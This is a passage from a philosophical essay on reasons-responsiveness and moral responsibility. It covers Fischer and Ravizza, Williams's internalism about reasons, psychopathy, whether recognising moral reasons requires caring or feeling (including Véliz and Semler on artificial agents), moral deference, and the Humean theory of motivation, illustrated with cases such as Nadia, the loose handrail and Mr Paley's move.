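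Fischer and Ravizza answer that Fred's fear is strong but not irresistible. They think this distinguishes him from a person with a truly irresistible urge or someone whose brain a manipulator was controlling, both of whom they would exempt. They hold that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any, and they infer that Fred's mechanism could have responded to the wedding itself. In their view, he is responsible but not blameworthy. In *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith*, Fischer (2006) calls responsibility the "gateway" to praise and blame. An agent is responsible if he has a minimal kind of control, but whether he deserves blame depends on other things, such as how hard it was for him to resist his desires.

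This makes Fred's responsibility rather thin, since he is eligible for blame that nobody should direct at him. The inference from the fire to the wedding also has a problem. Fischer and Ravizza discuss Brown, who is addicted to a pleasurable drug called Plezu and can refrain from taking it only when a strong reason gives him extra energy or focus. They conclude that a different mechanism is then operating, so his reaction doesn't show what his usual mechanism can do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael McKenna sees no basis for this conclusion, since Brown's usual mechanism might react only to strong reasons. But if Fischer and Ravizza are right about Brown, a similar point seems to apply to Fred. A house fire gives most people extra energy, and if it also gives Fred a different mechanism, his reaction to the fire doesn't show whether he could have gone to the wedding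 without one.

Fischer became willing to strengthen the reactivity requirement because of Fred's case, so that Fred would fail it. He thinks the theory could do without the claim that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason.

If reactivity is not all of a piece, an agent with a missing desire may have a gap in reactivity as well as in receptivity. The indifferent person on the staircase would have reported the loose handrail for $500. But unless reactivity is all of a piece, this doesn't show that she could have reported it for the stranger's sake, even if she recognised the danger to him as a reason.

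### Testing the agent instead of the mechanism

Some of these difficulties come from having to say which mechanism an agent acted from. It would be more natural to ask whether the agent herself responds to reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fischer and Ravizza avoided this approach because of Frankfurt's story. Black's presence means that Jones would do the act whatever reasons he had to refrain, so Jones himself looks unresponsive even though his deliberation responds to reasons.

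Fischer discusses Carl Ginet's proposal that we can test the agent after all. Ginet would consider Jones as he actually was, with the dispositions he had while Black did nothing, and ignore those he would have had if Black had interfered. Fischer finds this promising but suspects it only moves the problem, because we would need a rule for what belongs to the agent "as he actually was". McKenna has also defended a theory that applies the test to agents.

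An agent-based test does make it easier to hold Nadia's lack of concern fixed across scenarios. The lack clearly belongs to Nadia as she actually was, so we can't remove it by describing her mechanism more broadly. Ishtiyaque Haji gets a similar result with a mechanism-based test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he identifies the mechanism by the desire that led to the act, the motives that give this desire its strength, and the agent's values. If those stay the same in every scenario, a missing desire will presumably stay missing too.

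But testing the agent doesn't solve the problem of Tony, who as a whole person responds to reasons very well. So does Nadia, with 76 out of 100. An agent-based theory still needs a further requirement about the reason that was actually present. Testing the agent might, however, change the verdict on someone whose blindness is less complete. If Nadia let the door go out of a hurried habit but would have recognised the man's pain as a reason on reflection, she had the relevant capacity even though the habit didn't involve it.

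### Looking only at actual causes

All of these tests depend on what an agent would do in situations that never arise, and it isn't obvious why those situations should matter to what she actually did. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* offers an answer based on the philosopher David Lewis's account of causal explanation. Saying that an agent was responsive to reasons gives information about the causal history of her act, and so helps to explain it.

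In *Causation and Free Will*, Sartorio goes further, arguing that only the actual causes of our behaviour matter to our freedom. She can hold this view because she thinks absences can be causes. In her example, described in Franklin's (2016) review of the book, Frank chooses to shoot Furt but would not have done so if Furt had had five children. Sartorio concludes that the absence of this reason to refrain is one of the actual causes of Frank's choice. On her definition, an agent is sensitive to reasons if she acts partly because sufficient reasons to refrain are absent, for an appropriately wide range of such reasons.

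Franklin is not convinced by Sartorio's claim about absences. She supports it by pointing out that Frank would have chosen differently if the reason had been present, yet she has argued elsewhere that this kind of dependence is not enough for causation. Franklin also objects that her theory relies on several disputed claims about causation. Still, he thinks her theory is more plausibly about what actually happened than its rivals are.

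On Sartorio's account, Nadia let the door go partly because no one would fine her for it, letting go put her in no danger, and she had not promised to hold it. These absent reasons cover a wide range, but none of them concerns other people's pain, because their pain makes no difference to what she does. The definition doesn't settle whether her range is wide enough, so Tony's problem comes up again.

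It is still useful to ask, as the causal approach suggests, whether the lack of a desire helped cause the act. Nadia's lack of concern probably did, if she would have held the door had she cared about the man. The person with no wish to survive failed to report the handrail because he was in a hurry. If he would have hurried past it even with a normal fear of death, the missing desire was not a cause and gives us no reason to excuse him.

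### Degrees of responsiveness

In *Responsibility, Incompetence, and Psychopathy* (2013), David Brink thinks that Fischer and Ravizza ask too little of an agent's ability to act on reasons. He requires a responsible agent to regularly recognise sufficient reasons and regularly act on them. He imagines an agoraphobe who could leave her house only under an imminent threat of death, and doubts that we should hold her responsible for staying inside when going out was the only way to prevent a minor property crime. Fischer and Ravizza count Fred as responsible but don't blame him, while Brink's standard would give him an excuse.

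Brink deliberately leaves "regularly" vague, because responsiveness is a matter of degree and he doesn't claim to know exactly where the threshold for responsibility is. Coates and Swenson think responsibility itself comes in degrees. The more circumstances would have to change for an agent to recognise a reason or act on it, the less responsible the agent is. A slightly duller film might have been enough to get Thomas to the airport, while Marcia, in her depression, would have needed something like a fire. She is therefore less responsible than Thomas for breaking her promise.

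Degrees of responsibility are helpful when a desire is weak but not missing. Someone who recognises a stranger's pain as a reason in five scenarios out of 20 can be partly responsible for ignoring it, and we don't have to decide whether five is enough. But we still have to decide whether to grade an agent's responsiveness as a whole or separately for each kind of reason. If we grade Nadia's as a whole, she is largely responsible for hurting the man, and a little less responsible than she should be for breaking a promise she remembered perfectly well. If we grade each kind separately, she isn't responsible for hurting him and is nearly fully responsible for breaking the promise.

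The argument behind Brink's standard supports assessing responsiveness to each kind of reason separately. In work with Dana Nelkin, he developed the view that people are responsible for wrongdoing only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid it. Nadia's skill at keeping track of costs and promises didn't give her an opportunity to avoid hurting the man if she couldn't see his pain as a reason.

### Watching the agent over time

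Nicole Vincent argues that Fischer and Ravizza's test, which relies on imaginary scenarios, cannot justify blame or punishment. Vincent proposes replacing that part of their theory with a test of whether the mechanism responds to reasons often enough in the actual world over some period, which could be as long as the person's life.

A record can also show whether an agent learns, which a single set of scenarios cannot. Suppose that after several complaints Nadia begins to hold doors for people, and later, without further complaints, stops making jokes that upset her colleagues. She recognised no reasons of this kind at the start, but she could learn to recognise them. If people had explained the same thing to her for 20 years with no effect, it would be more reasonable to think she couldn't learn to.

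Actual records are harder to interpret than imaginary ones. A person who lives alone may have had few chances to notice anyone's pain, and someone who has ignored it for 20 years may be unwilling rather than unable to respond to it. Improvement can also mislead us. Nadia may have learned only that people complain when a door hits them. She would then be responding to her own interest in avoiding complaints, and would let the door go again if the man behind her were a stranger who was unlikely to complain.

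## Whether recognising a moral reason requires caring about it

If Nadia has learned only that people complain when a door hits them, she knows something about other people's pain but doesn't treat it as a reason. Her lack of concern seems to make her miss a reason to hold the door. Asking whether she could recognise that reason without caring about the man assumes that she has it. Perhaps someone who cares about nobody has no such reason, in which case Nadia missed nothing when she let the door go.

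### Bernard Williams and what a person already cares about

The philosopher Bernard Williams made the best-known case for internalism about reasons. Phan (2008), in *Are There Internal Reasons?*, sets out a later version of Williams's definition, on which a person has a reason to do something only if a "sound deliberative route" leads from the person's "subjective motivational set" to doing it.

The motivational set includes desires in the everyday sense, along with loyalties, projects, emotional habits and tendencies to value certain things. A deliberative route is reasoning that starts from these, and false beliefs make it unsound. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and thinks the bottle beside him contains it, when it contains petrol. He is inclined to drink what is in the bottle, but he has no reason to. If there is gin in the next room, he has a reason to fetch it even though he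 doesn't know it is there.

So what people have reason to do can differ a good deal from what they now want. Williams also counts imagination as a form of deliberation, since someone who clearly pictures what a plan involves may gain or lose a desire. But reasoning has to start from something the person cares about. In another of his examples, Owen Wingrave's father tells Owen that family tradition is a reason to join the army, but Owen hates everything about military life. If no sound reasoning could lead Owen from what he cares about to joining up, his father's claim is false.

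Harrison and Craig (1998), in *Internal and external reasons*, point out that Williams treats morality and prudence alike. On his view, I have a reason to be just only if I happen to want to be, and a reason to look after my distant future only if I care about it. A man who has no wish to survive, and who takes the stairs without touching the loose handrail, may therefore not be overlooking any reason concerning his own safety.

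The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) gives the usual reconstruction of Williams's argument:

1. A consideration can be a reason for someone to act only if, under suitable conditions, it could motivate that person to act.
2. Nothing can motivate a person without a desire. (This is the Humean theory of motivation.)
3. So a consideration can be a reason for someone to act only if the person has a desire that acting on it would serve.

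The argument is weaker than its reputation suggests. Its opening premise is a form of internalism, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects internalism altogether. Many philosophers also reject the Humean theory. Phan adds that even if action always requires a desire, the agent need not have had that desire beforehand. A rational person might come to want to report the handrail because she sees that she has a reason to.

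Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, agrees that the argument is very weak in this form, but thinks philosophers have universally misunderstood Williams. According to Phan, Finlay takes the real challenge to be explaining why anyone *should* be moved by a consideration unrelated to what they care about. Phan replies that this is a problem only if reasons must relate to what people care about, which is the point in dispute.

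### Reasons that hold whatever a person wants

Externalists deny that all reasons depend on the agent's motives in this way. T. M. Scanlon defines a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of something, with no reference to what anyone wants. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, he answers Williams with one of Williams's own examples, a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. Williams was willing to call the man cruel and inconsiderate, but not to say that he had a reason to treat her better unless something in his motivational set supported it. Scanlon replies that to call someone inconsiderate is to accuse him of failing to respond to certain considerations as reasons. If that failure is a defect in the man, it seems those considerations must be reasons for him.

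This is a good reply for anyone who thinks cruelty is partly a mistake about what matters. Williams can answer that a person may be defective by other people's standards without having any reason to meet them. But his position has an awkward consequence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia presents as a conflict between three claims: people have a reason to do something only if it serves a desire they have, if an act is wrong there is a reason not to do it, and some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever they want. The first two imply that Hitler's order of genocide was wrong only if he had some desire that not giving it would have served, which contradicts the third.

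Some philosophers resolve the conflict by denying that morality binds everyone, and others by allowing that an act can be wrong even if the agent had no reason to avoid it. Many instead reject internalism of Williams's kind. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong takes the externalist side in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, holding that even a psychopath has some reason not to cause intense pain, although the psychopath may underrate or deny that reason.

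Michael Smith proposed a compromise in which people's reasons depend on what they would desire if they had full information and had resolved the conflicts among their desires. He is optimistic that everyone would then desire the same things. If so, even a person who doesn't currently care about others has a reason to help them. Richard Joyce agrees that reasons depend on these desires, but thinks that people who started with different desires would end up with different ones. The disagreement is hard to resolve because nobody has ever had full information.

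### No reason to miss, or a reason missed

These views have different implications for the indifferent person on the staircase. Fischer and Ravizza define receptivity in terms of scenarios in which the agent *has* a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and they require some of the reasons she recognises to be moral.

| View of reasons | Is the danger to a stranger a reason for her to report the rail? | Can she meet the moral part of receptivity? |
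|---|---|---|
| Internalism, if no reasoning could lead her to care | No | No, because she has no such reason to recognise |
| Internalism, if imagining the fall would lead her to care | Yes | Yes, if she would then recognise it |
| Smith's compromise, if everyone's desires would converge | Yes | Only if she can recognise it as she is |
| Externalism | Yes | Only if she can recognise it as she is |

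The top row assumes that she has no other moral commitment, such as wanting to keep her word for its own sake. If so, she fails Fischer and Ravizza's test and isn't responsible. The explanation is odd, because the test is supposed to detect an inability to see reasons, and on this view she may see every reason she has. If she has overlooked nothing, someone could improve her only by changing what she cares about.

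On externalism, her lack of concern matters only if it prevents her from recognising a reason that exists. She might be unable to recognise it, like Nadia, or she might recognise it and ignore it. In the second case she still counts as reasons-responsive, because she is weakly reactive. Whether she is reasons-responsive therefore depends on what counts as recognising a moral reason.

### Fischer and Ravizza on psychopaths

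Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in connection with psychopaths, who profoundly lack empathy, remorse and guilt. Litton (2008), in *Responsibility status of the psychopath*, describes two camps. One holds that a general capacity for practical reasoning is enough for responsibility, so psychopaths, as philosophers often describe them, are responsible for the wrong they do. The other excuses psychopaths because it also requires the capacity to grasp and respond to distinctively moral reasons.

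Fischer and Ravizza belong to the second camp, because they require receptivity to some moral reasons. A person could be an excellent judge of prices, risks and other people's weaknesses and still fail to meet this requirement. Glenn, Focquaert and Raine (2015) read the theory as requiring responsiveness to both prudential and moral reasons, and conclude that it points towards absent or diminished responsibility in psychopathy.

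Many psychopaths can explain what morality forbids, so it is hard to say in what sense they are not receptive to moral reasons. Ramirez (2015), in *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath*, argues that Fischer and Ravizza's way of dealing with such problems relies on internalism about reasons. This is a serious objection because they want their theory to stay neutral about what reasons are. Ramirez also argues that psychopathy shows that receptivity depends on at least two systems, and that reactivity divides in the same way. If he is right, a theory that assesses mechanisms must explain how these systems make up one mechanism. The claim that reactivity is "all of a piece" would also be false, and success with one sort of reason would be little evidence of success with the other.

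Suppose a psychopath says that he shouldn't have hurt someone, but the person's pain doesn't move him at all. If we cite his indifference as evidence that he didn't really recognise a reason, we may be assuming, without noticing, that recognising a reason involves being moved by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this view judgment internalism and distinguishes it from internalism about which reasons exist. Judgment internalism concerns whether the psychopath sincerely thinks he has a reason, while Williams's view concerns whether he has one.

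Fischer and Ravizza could exempt him by adopting either view, but their account would then be less neutral. Judgment internalism also fits badly with their separation of receptivity from reactivity. It implies that Colin, the concert-goer who sees that the ticket costs far too much and buys it at any price, must be at least slightly inclined to refuse, or else he has not really recognised the reason.

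Fischer and Ravizza could avoid judgment internalism by defining recognition in terms of the part a consideration plays in the agent's judgement, whether or not it motivates the agent. Some psychopaths might then recognise moral reasons and be responsible. This is consistent with Fischer and Ravizza's view, which exempts only certain psychopaths, and whether a particular psychopath is responsible would depend on evidence about that person.

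They cannot as easily stay neutral about Williams's view, because their definition refers to reasons the agent has. They could instead ask whether the agent recognises the considerations that count as reasons within morality, even if these are not reasons *for her*. But an internalist would then ask why it is fair to blame her for ignoring something that gave her no reason to act, and answering that would require taking a position on reasons.

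Neil Levy faced a similar problem when he tried to determine whether psychopaths are responsible without taking sides in such debates. According to Matravers's *Holding Psychopaths Responsible*, Levy argues that psychopaths think harming people is wrong only because rules forbid it. Breaking a rule is usually much less serious than committing a moral wrong, so Levy infers that psychopaths are less responsible than ordinary people who do the same harm. Matravers doubts that anyone can complete this argument while staying neutral, because philosophers disagree about which capacities morality requires. Kantians look for a kind of practical reasoning, Humeans for sympathy, and Aristotelians for a combination of intellect and emotion.

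### Knowing the rule, giving it weight, and understanding why

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "recognise", which can mean three different things. The indifferent person may know that other people think it wrong not to report a loose handrail. She may herself treat the danger as a reason to report it. She may also understand why the danger is a reason to report it.

A person can know what others think is wrong without caring about anyone. Ramplin and Ayob report that philosophers often call psychopaths blind to moral reasons and compare them to colour-blind people. A driver who can't tell red from green can still stop at every red light if he knows that red is at the top, but this method fails when the lights have an unfamiliar layout.

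Sinnott-Armstrong thinks psychopaths have only this kind of knowledge and use moral words "in inverted commas". He notes that many legal systems ask whether a defendant could *appreciate* that an act was wrong, and distinguish this from knowing that it was. He explains appreciation in terms of implicit moral attitudes, which are rapid, automatic negative responses to wrongdoing, and uses experiments with prisoners to argue that psychopaths lack them. But it isn't clear why treating something as a reason should require an automatic response. A judge who has tried a hundred murders may no longer react automatically to the word, but she still knows as well as anyone what is wrong with murder.

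The philosopher Alison Hills has analysed understanding why something is wrong into six abilities, which Semler adopts. Applied to the handrail, they look like this:

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | A friend explains why it was wrong to say nothing about the rail, and she can follow |
| Explain it in her own words | She explains it to somebody else without repeating the friend's phrases |
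| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Hearing only that someone could fall, she concludes that it would be wrong to say nothing |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | She reaches the same conclusion about an uncovered manhole |
| Give the reason for the conclusion | Hearing only that it was wrong to say nothing, she explains that someone could have fallen |
| Give a similar reason for a similar conclusion | She does the same for the manhole |

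These are abilities to reason, and none of them obviously requires a desire, so an indifferent person with a good mind might have all six. But the atheist who knows which foods a religion forbids could similarly explain why it forbids one food and work out whether it forbids another, without concluding that it is wrong to eat either. Hills's abilities require the agent to conclude that something *is* wrong. We therefore can't use them to test whether the indifferent person gives moral considerations any weight herself, because she has them only if she does.

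So the case for requiring concern has to rest on giving weight to reasons. People who accept that something is a reason usually feel some pull towards acting on it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Max and Caroline are deciding whether to go to a restaurant with enormous onion rings and terrible parking, and each feels drawn both ways. But the encyclopedia treats this pull only as a sign, perhaps an imperfect one, that the onion rings and the parking are reasons.

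Suppose the indifferent person sits on a panel that investigates the fall. She concludes that the caretaker should have reported the rail because a stranger could get hurt. She would say so even if no regulation required him to report it, and she disagrees with colleagues who excuse him because everyone else ignored the rail too. She admits that she should have reported it herself, but feels nothing about having failed to. She is doing more than predicting what other people would say. Although she lacks much of the usual motivation, it is hard to name anything missing from her recognition of the reason. A judgment internalist will insist that she doesn't really mean what she says, but needs evidence for this besides her lack of motivation.

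If a person like this is possible, recognising a moral reason does not require caring about it. Caring might still make people better at recognising moral reasons. In *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, Denham examines the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch's claim that reliable and accurate moral evaluation depends on moral responsiveness. A kind person may notice that an old man is nervous on the stairs when an indifferent person would have to be told. This would make indifferent people less reliable judges of what matters morally, but they could still recognise moral reasons.

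Baxter (2017) also treats recognition as what matters. Baxter thinks that psychopaths are not responsible for failing to act on certain kinds of reasons, because they are unresponsive to reasons of those kinds, even though they are not mistaken about the facts that bear on their choices. In a later book, *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, Baxter adds that a lack of concern cannot in itself be an excuse. On this view, Nadia has an excuse if her indifference makes her unable to see pain as a reason, but the woman on the panel does not have that excuse.

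### Does recognition require feeling?

Véliz (2021) sets a stricter requirement in *Moral zombies*, arguing that only sentient beings, which can experience pleasure and pain, can be moral agents. Her moral zombies are imaginary creatures that act just as people do in moral matters but feel nothing. Suppose you ask one to stop stepping on your foot because it hurts, and it stops. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to your reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks a reason has to matter to the agent, and that nothing can matter to a being without feelings. An AI system might store a list of values and a numerical weight for each, but in her view it would not value anything.

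Semler replies that a being without feelings would lack part of the concept of pain, because it can't know how pain feels. But it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for an agent to know its obligations and how to fulfil them. She compares the agent to a blind person who learns that blue makes people feel calm and works out why red might suggest anger. Everyone's concepts are incomplete in some way, including the blind person's concept of colour.

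Véliz thinks a moral agent must have felt some pain and pleasure, though not every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler argues that one's own experience contributes less than it seems to. Having been sad doesn't enable a person to understand depression, and people know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer although they can't imagine what its suffering is like.

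These examples involve people who can feel, and Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the examples don't prove that a being without consciousness could have it. But they do show that moral understanding often goes well beyond the agent's own experience. Véliz therefore still needs to explain what having felt a little pain adds to everything else an agent can know about pain.

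Semler similarly thinks that cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone else feels, could give an agent all the information it needs to reason about other people's interests. Some philosophers cite psychopathy and autism to argue that moral agency requires affective empathy, which involves sharing the feeling, though others draw the opposite conclusion.

Véliz's final argument relies on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act morally. But even if that is true, it shows only that a moral agent needs desires. Semler points out that a desire need not involve any feeling, so a being without feelings could desire other people's welfare. It might even have more desires of this kind than selfish ones, since it wouldn't enjoy satisfying the selfish ones.

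Semler seems to have the stronger argument about feeling, but her reply doesn't show that an agent without *concern* can respond to moral reasons. In her main example, an agent helps a stranger because it believes that helping is right and wants to do what is right. This agent has no feelings, but it has a moral desire. Her argument therefore helps defend the task-only assistant against the objection that it feels nothing, but helps less against the objection that it has no basic desire for anyone's good. For that, the assistant needs the kind of defence that the woman on the panel provides.

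Semler also requires a moral agent to have "regulative control", meaning the ability to change its decisions as the reasons change. For example, someone dividing money between two people should divide it differently after learning that one had stolen from the other. This ability is close to what Fischer and Ravizza call reactivity. The driver with the broken steering could have it, although he lacks regulative control in Fischer's sense.

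Véliz wrote in 2021 that we can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it. Users can now often change what a language model does by giving it an argument, so the claim is out of date as a description of behaviour. But such a change doesn't show that the model treats the argument as a reason, just as the zombie's moving its foot doesn't show that the zombie treats anything as a reason.

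### Borrowed moral verdicts

An agent might respond correctly to moral reasons because it gets its answers from a reliable source. Gudmunsen (2023) argues in *Artificial Moral Agency* that an artificial system could in principle respond to moral reasons and still not be responsible, because it relied on moral deference (accepting someone else's moral verdict on trust).

Suppose the indifferent person has an adviser on her phone that is always right about morality. When she asks about the handrail, it tells her to report it because someone could fall. If the adviser is part of her mechanism, she identifies moral reasons correctly in every scenario, and in an orderly pattern. She would also act on some reasons, such as a reward, so she seems to pass Fischer and Ravizza's test. But if somebody reversed the adviser's answers, she would repeat the new ones just as confidently. Her verdicts depend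 on the danger to other people only as long as the adviser's answers do.

Semler describes a similar agent who identifies moral reasons, weighs them and acts accordingly, all by following a rulebook. She compares this to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules about the symbols. She counts the rulebook-follower as responsive to moral reasons but denies that he has moral understanding, which she treats as a separate requirement. Fischer and Ravizza do not include this requirement in their definitions, so they could exclude him only by denying that he recognises the reasons himself, or perhaps that the mechanism is his own.

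In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy (2014) argues that psychopaths may not deserve full blame even if they know what morality requires. Part of his argument is that how much blame is appropriate also depends on how an agent came to know this.

Everyone takes some moral judgements from other people, however. Children take most of theirs from their parents, and a new nurse may trust a colleague about when to tell a patient bad news. This deference doesn't undermine responsibility, because they can usually come to see the reasons for themselves, and would object if advised to do something plainly cruel. The woman with the phone can't do this. She can repeat the explanation about the handrail, but without the adviser she would have nothing to say about the manhole.

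Caring about morality is not enough for recognising moral reasons. Even if she wanted above all to do the right thing, she might consult the adviser more often and always obey it, but she still wouldn't see for herself why the danger mattered.

The task-only assistant may have learned what it knows about right and wrong from human judgements, but children learn this way too. What the assistant can do with those judgements matters more. If it can identify a danger that none of its examples covered, and explain what is wrong with an instruction to ignore that danger, it is not merely deferring. It is merely deferring, like the woman with the phone, if its verdicts change whenever the source changes, however harmful the new verdicts are.

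## Whether acting on a moral reason requires a desire

The indifferent woman on the panel agreed that she should have reported the loose handrail, because a stranger could get hurt. To pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, she must also be reactive to reasons, and a missing desire could make an agent fail here too. Many philosophers think that nobody acts without a desire. If they are right, someone who lacks the relevant desire might see a moral reason clearly but be unable to act on it.

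### Belief, desire and direction of fit

According to the Humean theory of motivation, a belief can move an agent to act only in combination with a desire. The theory takes its name from David Hume, who called reason "the slave of the passions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes it as probably still the dominant view, and gives the example of someone who believes that an antibiotic will cure an infection. That belief alone gives her no inclination to take the drug, since she might have no infection or no interest in getting better.

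Moral beliefs can also seem insufficient to motivate action. Two people may both believe that they have a duty to give to famine relief, yet only one of them gives. Humeans infer that the giver has a desire that the other lacks. Their opponents reply that the two may differ in some further belief, or that the second person's moral motive may have been outweighed by a stronger one.

Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, offered a more ambitious argument, based on what philosophers call direction of fit. Suppose I believe that the kettle is full. If I look inside and find it empty, I normally stop believing it. If I *want* the kettle to be full, finding it empty doesn't stop me wanting it, and I am likely to go and fill it. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire disposes a person to make the world match it. As Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space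 for cognitivist motivational internalism*, presents it, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit.
3. Only a desire is a state of that kind.
4. So anyone who acts for a reason has a desire.

People needn't think about their desires when they act. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, repeats a point he first made with Philip Pettit. If a woman wants to help people in need and sees that somebody needs help, she will attend to that person's need, and her desire will influence her without her thinking about it. The need is then her motivating reason, the consideration for which she acts, but she would not have acted on it without the desire.

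### Whether a judgement can move someone by itself

Thomas Nagel accepted that a desire accompanies every intentional act but denied that the desire always helps to motivate the act. In an example of Philippa Foot's, a man goes shopping today because he will otherwise be hungry tomorrow. He wants to avoid being hungry, but Nagel thought this followed trivially from the fact that the prospect of hunger moved him to go shopping. His belief about tomorrow may have been all that moved him, with the desire arising from that belief. Similarly, a belief about other people's interests could move someone who had no earlier desire for their good.

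Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, thinks this argument has had far more influence than it deserves. Even if the description of what the man did entails that he had the desire, the desire may still be one of the causes of his doing it. If a man has sunburn, it follows that the sun burned him, but the sun still caused the burn. Pigden seems right about this. Nagel shows that we can't establish the Humean theory merely by pointing out that people who act always want something, but not that the theory is false.

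Kantians go further and hold that knowing one's duty is enough to move a rational agent. Pigden illustrates the view with a rational mantis from Mars who finds human brains delicious and has no desire to consider anyone's interests or to do the right thing. On the Kantian view, knowing that it would be wrong to eat a brain could be enough to stop her. If it didn't stop her, she would not be fully rational.

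Human experience gives some support to the view that a belief can motivate action without a desire. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau points out that people who resist a strong temptation usually say they did so because they believed it was right, and don't mention a desire. He also describes a woman who goes to law school in the mistaken belief that she wants to be a lawyer, and discovers during a summer job that she loves carpentry. If she never had the desire to be a lawyer, her belief must have motivated her to go. Humeans answer that she may have wanted to please her parents, and that people are poor judges of their own motives. May (2013) replies in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do* that the Humean theory excludes some of the ways people ordinarily explain actions, so Humeans have the burden of proof. But both sides can explain these cases, and neither explanation is obviously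 better.

Other critics attack the third step of Smith's argument, which says that only a desire can be a state that the world has to fit. They propose single states, sometimes called "besires", that both represent something as true and motivate. Smith replies that such a state would be incoherent, because a person who found that what it represented was not so would tend both to give it up and to keep it. Bromwich answers that the two tendencies can concern different things. If I believe that keeping a promise is right, I will give up the belief if I find good evidence against it. The belief also disposes me to keep the promise, but that is different from making it *true* that keeping the promise is right, so the two tendencies do not conflict.

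Smith also objects that depression can take away people's motivation and leave their moral beliefs intact, which could not happen if the belief and the motivation were one state. Bromwich responds that depression affects thinking too, and cites studies of how depressed people come to see themselves and their future too negatively. That is true, but it doesn't show that depressed people lose their moral beliefs. Marcia, who broke her promise because she couldn't get off the couch, says that she ought to have gone to the airport and gives a sensible reason. It would be surprising if she didn't believe it. So at least some moral beliefs seem able to exist without the motivation that usually goes with them.

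How much this matters for reactivity depends partly on what "desire" means. Michael Huemer, in *Moral Motivation*, points out that if we count every kind of motive as a desire, it is trivially true that every intentional act stems from one. Hull (2023), in *The Detoxification of Desire*, thinks we should use the word this way, as physicists use "force" for whatever changes an object's motion. If a desire is any state that disposes an agent to bring something about, then the indifferent woman desires to report the rail as soon as her judgement disposes her to do so.

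Humeans and their opponents disagree less than they first appear to. May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, notes that many opponents of the Humean theory accept that normal action requires a desire, but dispute whether the desire has to exist before the moral judgement. *Desire, Judgment, and Reason* (2007) explores a view that Nagel described but did not pursue, on which all motivation involves desire but desires are themselves open to rational assessment. On this view, an agent who lacks a desire need not go on lacking it.

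### One promise, four motives

Even if the Humeans are right that every act requires an earlier desire, it doesn't follow that every act requires the same one. A traveller needs some means of transport, but she doesn't need a bicycle if there is also a train. An agent who lacks one desire can therefore still be reactive to a reason if she has another desire that would lead her to act on that reason once she recognised it.

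Humeans can readily accept this, since, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they need not tie moral motivation to any particular desire. A person might do what she thinks she ought to do because she cares about someone's welfare, or because she wants her neighbours to think well of her. Smith, in *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, makes a similar point about self-control. He imagines resisting some delicious but unhealthy food by picturing his mother's disappointed face, since he has promised her not to give in. An extraterrestrial who never had a mother couldn't do that, but might control itself in some other way, perhaps one that humans would find hard to understand.

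A costly promise shows how far one desire can substitute for another. In four versions of the same story, Sylvia, Dermot, Rolf and Alice have each promised to help an elderly neighbour, Mr Paley, move house on Saturday. On Friday evening, somebody offers each of them $400 for a day's work that Saturday. They all recognise that the promise is a sufficient reason to turn the job down. If they hadn't promised, Mr Paley would have hired a removal firm and they would have taken the job.

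Sylvia acts from sympathy. Mr Paley is counting on her, and she doesn't want him left alone with his boxes. Dermot feels very little for Mr Paley but wants to do whatever is right. Rolf wants to follow a set of rules, including one to keep promises. Alice wants other people's approval. None of them has any other desire that would lead them to help, and in the original story all four turn down the job. The table shows what happens if we change one fact at a time.

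| Change in the facts | What they ought to do | Sylvia | Dermot | Rolf | Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Help | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Mr Paley has forgotten the promise, and nobody else knows of it | Help | Helps | Helps | Helps | Takes the job |
| Mr Paley has been so rude that it is hard to feel sorry for him | Help | Takes the job | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| On the way, they find an injured man who needs a lift to hospital | Break the promise | Drives him | Drives him | Goes to Mr Paley | Drives him if somebody is watching |
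| A clever friend privately convinces them that it would be right to take the job | Help | Helps | Takes the job | Helps | Helps |

Each of them goes wrong in different circumstances. Sylvia loses her sympathy when Mr Paley is unpleasant. Rolf's rule has no exception for emergencies. He could add one, but he would need to think of the next exception too. Dermot goes wrong only when he has a false belief about what is right. That is a failure to recognise a reason, since he would have kept the promise if he had still thought it mattered.

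Sympathy therefore isn't necessary for acting on a moral reason. Dermot and Rolf act without it, and when Mr Paley is rude they do better than Sylvia. If the indifferent person on the staircase had Dermot's wish to do right, she could report the handrail because it was right, without any basic desire for the stranger's good. A person with no wish to survive could have the motives of Sylvia, Dermot and Rolf all at once. The task-only assistant is most like Rolf. It could keep a promise if its rules required that, but it might also drive past the injured man.

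Alice is harder to classify because her promise affects what she does, but only while people know about it. Without the promise, she would have taken the money. She acts on the prospect of disapproval, which usually but not always accompanies breaking a promise. In *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, Darwall (2003) distinguishes having a goal from taking something as a reason, and thinks Humeans have paid too little attention to the difference. Keeping the promise happens to serve a goal Alice has, but the promise is never her reason for keeping it.

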